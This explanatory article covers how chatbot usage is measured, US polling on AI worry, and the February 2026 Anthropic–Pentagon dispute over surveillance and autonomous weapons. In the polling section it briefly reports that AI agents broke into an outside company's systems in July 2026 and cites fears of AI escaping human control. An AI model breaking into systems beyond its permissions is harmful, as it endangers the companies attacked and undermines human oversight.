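# Public concern about AI safety and how chatbot users respond to news about AI companies

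## AI companies, their chatbots and how users are counted

Public concern about AI safety is the worry that artificial intelligence will do harm, whether through everyday failures such as false answers or through systems that escape human control. Pollsters have measured this concern for years, and now that chatbots are mass consumer products, people who dislike what an AI company does can also stop using its product or switch to a rival's. The best-known test of whether they do came in late February 2026. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) fell out over the military use of AI, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, and some people deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT and installed Anthropic's Claude. Nearly all the user numbers available for judging how many people did so, for how long and why are commercial estimates.

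A chatbot here means a consumer AI product that answers in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, still has the largest audience. Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Microsoft has Copilot and Meta has Meta AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the American search start-up Perplexity named their chatbots after themselves.

The Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Pew ran the survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, just before the Pentagon dispute peaked, so the 6% is a rough baseline for Claude. Because that baseline is small, even a modest number of new users would be a large percentage increase.

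The developers' own totals are hard to compare because some count weekly users and others count monthly users. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, lists 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT (OpenAI, September 2026) and 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app (Google's parent Alphabet, July 2026). Momentic found no current figure for Claude.

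Most people do not pay for AI chatbots. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used card-spending data to estimate that 4.5% of US consumers had an active personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. ChatGPT had about three times as many paying US consumers as either rival. Fewer than one in twenty US consumers can therefore protest by cancelling a subscription, the most direct way to reduce a developer's revenue, and the rest can only use the product less.

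### Switching, staying and using several

Switching chatbots is easy in principle. The large chatbots have free versions, so a user can open an account with a rival in a minute or two. A subscriber can cancel in the account settings or through the phone's app store. Memory import also lets users transfer some of the personal details that their old chatbot stored to a new one.

Heavy users tend to stick with AI apps out of habit. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a May data brief from a firm that estimates app use, sorts people by how often they open AI apps. About 68% of the most frequent users stayed in that group from one month to the next, and practically none stopped using AI apps. Among the least frequent users, half stopped in any given month. These people left AI apps altogether, so the figures are only indirect evidence about switching between them. Still, they suggest that a boycott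 would most easily recruit infrequent users, many of whom would have stopped anyway.

Old conversations also discourage switching, since a long archive of work or personal chats is harder to move than a page of notes. Some users never chose their chatbot. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from OECD.AI, notes that older people lean towards Copilot and suggests that built-in referrals from other Microsoft products and employer-funded subscriptions may be the reason. An employee with a workplace account can disapprove of the chatbot's developer and still use it for work.

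Phones and browsers also steer people to particular chatbots, on a larger scale. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes Gemini's rise in web traffic partly to Google's promotion on Android phones, including notifications that lead from a search into a Gemini chat. OpenAI has no comparable operating system or office suite, a disadvantage that EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* treats as central. This makes reactions to company conduct harder to study, because user numbers can change by millions for reasons unrelated to people's opinions of the companies.

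Many people also use more than one chatbot, though estimates of how many vary widely. S&P Global (2025) surveyed American internet users and found that 73% of those who had used a generative AI tool had used ChatGPT, about 40% Gemini, 26% Copilot and 25% Meta AI. These figures add up to about 164%, so this group had tried an average of at least 1.6 tools each. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of volunteers' recorded browsing, found that about 40% of chatbot users used more than one. The February edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) put the figure at about 20% for users of AI apps.

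Estimates of how many people use more than one chatbot are lower when the measure is narrower. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025). Greider, in *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out*, a sponsored article by the data firm Sensor Tower, reported that 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also had Claude's. Much of the variation arises because some estimates count people who have ever tried another chatbot, while others count those who used one that week. On any of these figures, some new Claude users kept ChatGPT, so downloading one app does not prove that a person has stopped using the other. Nor does keeping an app show that a person still uses it as much, since they can move most of their questions to a rival without deleting anything.

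### What each number counts

News reports pick up app-store rank, an app's place in a store's download chart, faster than any other figure. Rank reflects recent downloads, not the number of users. A small app can therefore rank above one with a billion users, most of whom installed it long ago. Rank also doesn't show how many more downloads one app had than the next.

Download figures count installations, so a person who tries an app once adds as much to the total as one who opens it every day. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* gives 1.9 billion downloads of the ChatGPT app between October 2024 and September 2025. At the end of that period, OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users on all devices.

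Uninstalls, the headline figure of 28 February 2026, count deletions of an app from phones. It is easy to read too much into them, because deleting an app does not by itself close the account or cancel the subscription, and the person may keep using the chatbot in a browser. The person may also have stopped opening the app months before deleting it.

Daily active users are the people who open an app on a given day, even briefly. This measure comes closer to real use, but someone who opens ChatGPT and Claude on the same day counts once for each. Churn is the share of an app's users in one period who do not return in the next. It should be compared with churn in an ordinary month, because many casual users leave every month. Churn also includes people who later return. Apptopia found that about a quarter of those who had dropped AI apps came back to them each month.

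Web visits count trips to a site. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* defines a visit as ending after 30 minutes without activity or at midnight, so one person can make several in a day. A purely technical change can make these counts misleading. In September 2026, Microsoft began sending visitors from Copilot's old web address to a new one. Momentic calculated that traffic to the old address fell by 52% in October, while Copilot's total traffic across both addresses was flat.

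Subscription data show who cares enough to pay, but they are delayed and incomplete. Someone who cancels halfway through a month has usually paid to the end of it, so the cancellation doesn't appear in payment data until weeks later, or up to a year later on an annual plan. Data from consumers' cards leave out accounts that employers pay for. Subscriber counts can also change without any new decision by customers. Moore notes that Gemini's count rose when Google moved older paying customers onto its AI plan.

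### How the estimates come about

Apple and Google do not publish raw download numbers, so outside firms estimate them using different methods. AppTweak, which sells such estimates, concedes that no outside firm can be perfectly accurate without the raw numbers.

Apptopia mainly infers an app's figures from data on other apps. According to its *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*, more than 225,000 apps share their real figures with the firm. It builds statistical models on that data and applies them to every other app, using ranks, ratings and other public details scanned hourly from the stores. Apptopia claims to come within 20% of true values and to do better on trends and market shares. For an app with 10 million daily users, a 20% margin allows any estimate from 8 to 12 million. A reported overnight rise of 10% is then believable only if the model errs by about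 the same amount on both days. That assumption is fair in a quiet week but less reliable when a news story has just changed the usual relation between rank and use.

If a firm infers downloads partly from rank, then "Claude reached number one" and "Claude's downloads soared" are not independent evidence, which journalists tend to miss. Both statements may be based on the same observation.

Sensor Tower relies more on a panel of consumers. Its *Responsibly Sourced* describes how they use apps that the company publishes and agree in return to share de-identified data from their phones. Sensor Tower combines the panel data with app-store data, its own models and other firms' datasets. Unlike a store chart, panel data can show whether people keep opening an app after installing it and which other apps they use. But people who install such apps and agree to share their data may differ from people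 who refuse, and the estimate for a small chatbot on a single day may be based on few panellists.

Similarweb is the usual source for web traffic figures. According to the OECD.AI team, it combines data from an anonymous panel of millions of internet users, analytics that partner websites share directly, and public information. Graphite, a marketing agency, compared Similarweb's monthly figures with the actual records of eight websites. The median correlation was 0.83 worldwide, but correlations for individual sites ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. Estimates can correlate well with actual traffic and still be too high or too low. Graphite could not check the app data, and the study's author, who sells search-marketing services, declares a financial interest in AI use being large.

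Usage counts of this kind don't record users' motives. They count an uninstall the same way whether the person was angry about a military contract or needed space for photographs.

### Percentages from one day to the next

In a crisis, reports usually give the day-over-day change, which is the percentage change from the previous day's count. Averages of these changes are misleading. Suppose an app has 100,000 downloads on Monday, 125,000 on Tuesday and 100,000 on Wednesday. The changes are +25% and −20%, so their average is +2.5%, even though the app had the same number of downloads on Wednesday as on Monday.

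The two percentages have different bases, since the rise is 25% of 100,000 and the fall is 20% of 125,000. If downloads kept alternating this way for 30 days, the average daily change would still be +2.5%. A reader who compounded that figure would expect downloads to have more than doubled (1.025³⁰ ≈ 2.1), although they would not have grown at all. The correct method is to multiply the daily ratios (1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00) or compare the first day with the last.

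A large percentage increase in one day's deletions can involve a small share of users. If an app has 50 million users and 10,000 delete it on a normal day, a jump to 40,000 deletions is a 300% increase, but the extra deletions amount to 0.06% of users. The day of the week also matters, because people use their phones differently on weekends and workdays. A day-over-day figure for Saturday, 28 February 2026 compares a weekend day with a working Friday.

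### Why ChatGPT's share is 38%, or 81%

A chatbot's share of use is its portion of all users, visits or sessions. Four estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the highest, which comes from Graphite. Sensor Tower's estimate uses a measure called True Audience, which its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) defines as unique users across mobile app and web.

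| Estimate | What it counts | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | Daily users of chatbot apps in the US | April 2026 | 38.1% |
| Sensor Tower, in EMARKETER | Unique users across app and web | May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Similarweb, in The Decoder | Visits to chatbot websites | Spring 2026 | 56.7% |
| Graphite, in EconoTimes | Web visits plus app sessions, six services | September 2026 | Over 81% |

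Counting people and counting sessions would give different answers even with perfect data. In an invented group of ten people, six use only ChatGPT, two use only Gemini and two use both. ChatGPT reaches eight of the ten, or 80%. A market share is based on the sum of the two chatbots' users, which is twelve because two people are counted twice, so ChatGPT's share is 67%. If ChatGPT's users each open it six times a day and Gemini's users each open it twice, ChatGPT has 48 of 56 sessions, or 86%.

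The 57% and 81% figures both draw on Similarweb's data, but they differ because the 81%, from Graphite, includes app use. Graphite counted 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September 2026, out of about 76 billion for the six services. Based on Momentic's figures from Similarweb, ChatGPT had only about 5.9 billion web visits that month, and all six services had about 10.2 billion. Subtracting the web visits from Graphite's total leaves about 66 billion app sessions, so the 81% mostly reflects use on phones. ChatGPT had about 84% of those app sessions, compared with 58% of the web visits.

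Treating web visits and app sessions as equivalent may also overstate how much phones matter. A web visit can include pauses of up to half an hour, whereas an app session covers only the time the app is in use. An afternoon of on-and-off questions could count as one visit on a laptop and half a dozen sessions on a phone.

Apptopia's figure also covers phones, yet it is the lowest of the four, partly because it counts a person once a day however often they return. The focus on the US probably doesn't explain the low figure, since ChatGPT's web share in October 2026 was higher there than worldwide (62.9% against 56.6%). The choice of rivals and Apptopia's own estimation models seem likelier causes. Blacker gave Grok 15.2% of daily app users in January 2026, when it had 3.5% of web visits in Momentic's table. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT had roughly three times Claude's daily app users in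 the US in April, while Moore, using Sensor Tower's monthly counts, put ChatGPT at 14 times Claude's size on mobile in August. Differences in country, month and counting period can explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Momentic's web comparison leaves out Meta AI, which has no separate website of the required kind, along with Character.AI and the big Chinese-language chatbots such as Doubao. Adding any of them would lower ChatGPT's share. Other measures give different results. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of the clicks that chatbots sent to other websites in April.

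A chatbot's share of visits can fall even when nobody leaves, which is another problem with using it to judge whether news drives users away. According to Momentic, ChatGPT's web visits in October 2026 were only 2% lower than a year earlier, but its share of visits was 16.5 percentage points lower because Gemini and Claude had grown.

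## How worried people say they are about AI

Polls, unlike user counts, can measure stated concern, the worry people report when surveyed, whether or not it affects their behaviour. By autumn 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them, but the size of the majority depended heavily on how pollsters asked.

### The polls of September and October 2026

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The university's release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

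Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm. In the leaders of AI companies, 45% of adults had no trust at all, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. The question covered these leaders as a group, so distrusting them gives a chatbot user no particular reason to prefer one company to another.

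Support for regulation was broader still, with 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% against. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

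Two polls from the week before also found concern about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September.

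Some headlines overstated poll answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, which a person can believe without being terrified.

All these polls took place after AI agents broke into an outside company's systems in July and after industry leaders called for a slowdown, so respondents may have been more worried than usual. The polls also sampled only people in the United States, so their percentages don't show what people elsewhere think.

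### Which worries have grown

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, though Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently.

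HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University polled in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this an 11% increase, but it is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%. In September the figure was 53%, which is too close to 55% to distinguish from no change.

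Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) suggests how Pew and Quinnipiac can both be right. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparison starts in April 2025, when Gallup's figure was low, so part of the rise may be a return to how people felt in 2023. Responses to Pew's question didn't show the dip, perhaps because people can stay concerned about a technology while deciding that its benefits and harms balance out.

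Worry about jobs has risen more consistently. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) cites Quinnipiac polling in which 70% expected fewer job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% a year earlier, and 30% feared for their own jobs, up from 21%.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has also grown. The best evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel study that surveyed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12 points in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed level.

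| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 52% (Aug 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, in HotHardware | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) |
| The same question | Quinnipiac University | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
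| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Oppose a data centre nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Oppose a data centre nearby | Quinnipiac, in Claims Journal | 65% (Mar 2026) | 72% (Sept 2026) |

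The worries that clearly grew were about jobs and data centres, and neither is a good reason to switch chatbots. Every large developer needs data centres, and workers who fear being replaced have no obvious reason to think Gemini is less of a threat to their jobs than ChatGPT.

Quinnipiac asked the daily-harm question in March and again in September, which gives a rough test of whether the summer's safety incidents changed opinion, and the result barely moved. Fear of catastrophe may have changed more. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in a September headline, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for the survival question.

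Averages can also hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

### Who worries most

The party gap is now wide on some questions and narrower on others. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

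Part of the gap between the parties probably reflects who is in government. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose 20 points to 74%. The parties barely differed in 2024 on whether US companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that they would. Trump has resisted slowing AI down, which gives his supporters a reason to play down the risk and his opponents a reason to stress it. Chatbot use can't explain the split, since 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots.

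How concern varies with age depends on the question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 35% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were more often unsure (21% against 8%), and leaving out unsure respondents narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8. Gallup found the same tendency among young adults, with the share of under-30s who thought AI does more harm than good rising from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

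Yet AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of voters by an advocacy group, found that concern rose with age, from 41% among those aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that concern was about equally common in all adult age groups in Quinnipiac's March poll. Answers to Pew's question about pace also varied little by age, with 61% to 65% of each group answering "too quickly". People can evidently be concerned about AI without expecting a bad outcome. A retired person, for example, may find AI alarming without having a firm view of its effects over 20 years.

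Polls also differ on whether young people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Texas Scorecard reported that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI's role in the job market. But in Gallup's survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May also found that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect job losses.

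Women are more worried than men on each of Pew's main measures. For example, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Among women, 33% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 17% for the better, while men were almost evenly divided (27% and 29%). Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men use one every day, compared with 20% of women.

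People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it in general, but they are about as worried as non-users about privacy and local data centres. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected it to harm privacy, and 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centres.

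### Why use and worry can grow together

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In August 2024, only 33% had ever used one. That figure includes people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, so use may have grown by more than 16 percentage points.

Worry about AI hasn't fallen as more people have started using it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools dropped from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026. Expectations of harm in daily life rose over the same year. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, 48% used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in half a year, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years.

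AI use has grown less steadily than these figures suggest. Annenberg found that the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter to 16% in summer, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. School and work holidays might partly explain these changes.

One possible explanation is that the people who worry about AI are not the people who use it. Anthropic (2026) paid for a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran online in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, against 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. But if using AI makes people less worried, the spread of chatbots should have lowered national concern, though only slightly. In Annenberg's summer figures, users were about 19 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact, so turning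 16% of the population from non-users into users would lower the share of people expecting one by about 3 points. Pew's measure of concern has not fallen even that much since 2024.

Worry may also keep people from using chatbots. Among Pew's non-users, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using them, and 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. But familiarity alone doesn't seem to remove worry, and the difference between users and non-users is not always large. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans. Adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

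Some people may use AI without having chosen it. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and 60% of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Pew didn't ask those workers whether they had a choice.

Another explanation is that people judge chatbots by what the product does for them and AI by what it may do to everyone. Among the chatbot users Pew surveyed, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. Among all adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected it to have one on themselves. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found a wider gap, with 40% of Americans rating generative AI very or extremely risky for society and 23% rating it that risky for themselves. The same person can also expect AI to do great good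 in one field and great harm in another. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 69% expected it to damage privacy.

Better AI could also increase both use and worry, since a system that does a task well is more useful but also more threatening to people who do that task for a living. Gallup found that the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans had fallen since 2023 for driving (down 7 points), financial advice (down 6) and medical advice (down 5). In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about job loss than people with no more than a high school education. Anthropic points out that the most educated people already do more work that overlaps with what people ask AI to do.

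The split between personal benefit and social harm fits the evidence best, because it also explains why heavy users are as worried about privacy as everyone else. That split is a poor basis for a boycott, because a worried user who leaves gives up a benefit they notice every day to reduce a harm to society very slightly.

### How the question changes the answer

Combining "very" and "somewhat" answers can nearly double a result, as it did for Quinnipiac's survival question. Anthropic's survey used an even lower threshold, counting anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale as worried. Its 64% figure for worry about job loss therefore includes people who were only slightly worried.

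How the question is asked matters as much. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Within days of that poll's release, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose any number of words from a list to describe their feelings about advances in AI. In that poll, 47% chose "concerned", 54% "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". Both polls are sound, but people asked for their level of concern will usually admit to some, while people given a list may choose a milder word.

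Few people mention danger when they aren't given a list of answers to choose from. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 4% said something negative about AI. The 4% understates worry, because Pew asked for a type of AI and not an opinion. But the answers do suggest that many people think of chatbots before catastrophe when they hear "AI".

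Any one fear ranks lower on a long list. Anthropic's survey offered 20 possible harms and asked people to flag those that concerned them personally. Only job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%) worried a majority. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people, so the figure for AI "going rogue" was between a quarter and a half. Quinnipiac's figure for a threat to human survival is much higher, at 73%. Part of the difference may be due to the summer's incidents, which came between the two surveys, and part to Quinnipiac asking about survival on its own.

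Middle and "not sure" options also move the totals. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer on daily harm and got 53%. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. More than half (52%) took that option, which left 39% for more harm. Answers about the pace of AI look remarkably stable across pollsters until the undecided come out:

| Pollster | Too fast | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
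|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 1% | 65% |

If Pew had not offered "not sure" as an answer, some of the people who chose it would probably have said the pace was about right, and others that it was too fast. The two headline figures are almost identical, but opinion may still have changed between February and September.

Campaign groups tend to add examples or conditions to their survey questions. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. About 63% said yes. The examples remind people of the worst cases just before they answer, and it is easy to agree that something "could" happen. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which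 campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports that half of Americans thought significant harm to humanity very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can agree with that without being very worried.

Anthropic sells a chatbot and has proposed mandatory safety testing, so it benefits from evidence that the public wants safety rules. Its survey also produced an unflattering result for its industry. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest score of any institution on the list, which agrees with Quinnipiac's finding on AI leaders. The large sample cuts the margin of sampling error to 0.6 points, but it doesn't correct for a leading question or a panel whose members differ from the public.

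The largest majorities come from questions that don't involve a trade-off. Quinnipiac did ask about one trade-off, and people preferred safety to staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and Claims Journal notes that the poll doesn't show whether they would put that or safety first. Support can also fall when people are offered an alternative. In AIPI's own report, 57% of voters supported banning local data centres when they considered a ban alone, but 38% did when they could choose standards instead. In Anthropic's survey, 27% picked slowing development for safety as one of the three steps most likely to make AI serve humanity, whereas 77% in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to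 slow down or stop.

Even a fear that AI will cause human extinction may have little effect on voters' political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. These figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference between the groups.

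Jain's phrase "don't care" may be unfair. A voter can take the risk of extinction seriously and still put the cost of living first, because rent is due this month and no candidate offers a convincing way to prevent extinction. The poll also predates the July incidents. By October, Claims Journal was describing AI as a key issue in the midterm elections, largely because of data centres and jobs.

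## The Pentagon dispute of February 2026 in the app data

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same military customer within two days of each other, which gave chatbot users a reason to prefer one company to the other. General worry about AI gives them little reason to do so.

### Two conditions and a deadline

Anthropic was already a military supplier. Until shortly before the dispute, it was the only leading AI developer approved for use in classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. Its terms did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War,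 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. That wording did not allow Anthropic's two exceptions.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work as a possible source of sabotage or spying. They also raised the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could let the military use Claude without Anthropic's consent.

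Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each condition. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's AI too unreliable for them, though he accepted that they may one day be vital to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

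Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. If the law banned everything Anthropic feared, the two sides' wording would have had the same effect on surveillance, but the effect would have differed in Amodei's example of purchased data.

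The Pentagon also doubted that it could depend on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, noted that Anthropic could change the model. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

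Outside experts had mixed views. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led a Pentagon AI project, called Anthropic's limits reasonable. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, agreed that AI models like Anthropic's are too unreliable for weapons, but blamed the company for years of hype about what the models could do.

On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in a post that accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" (reproduced in Jacob_Peacock (2026), *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

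### OpenAI's agreement

Earlier that Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sided with Anthropic in a television interview and suggested that most of the industry shared the company's limits. Hours after Hegseth's post, Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims stronger protections than any earlier classified AI deal, including Anthropic's. OpenAI listed the same two prohibitions and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that it could enforce them through technical control. The models would run only in the cloud, which OpenAI considers unsuitable for fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI would also run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. It said it had asked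 the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and that it opposed the label on Anthropic.

OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so OpenAI relied on its technical limits everywhere else. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise and xAI had accepted it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic objected that the legal language in the last wording it received would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

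On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published additions to the contract that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources, which was the gap Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman admitted the same day that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

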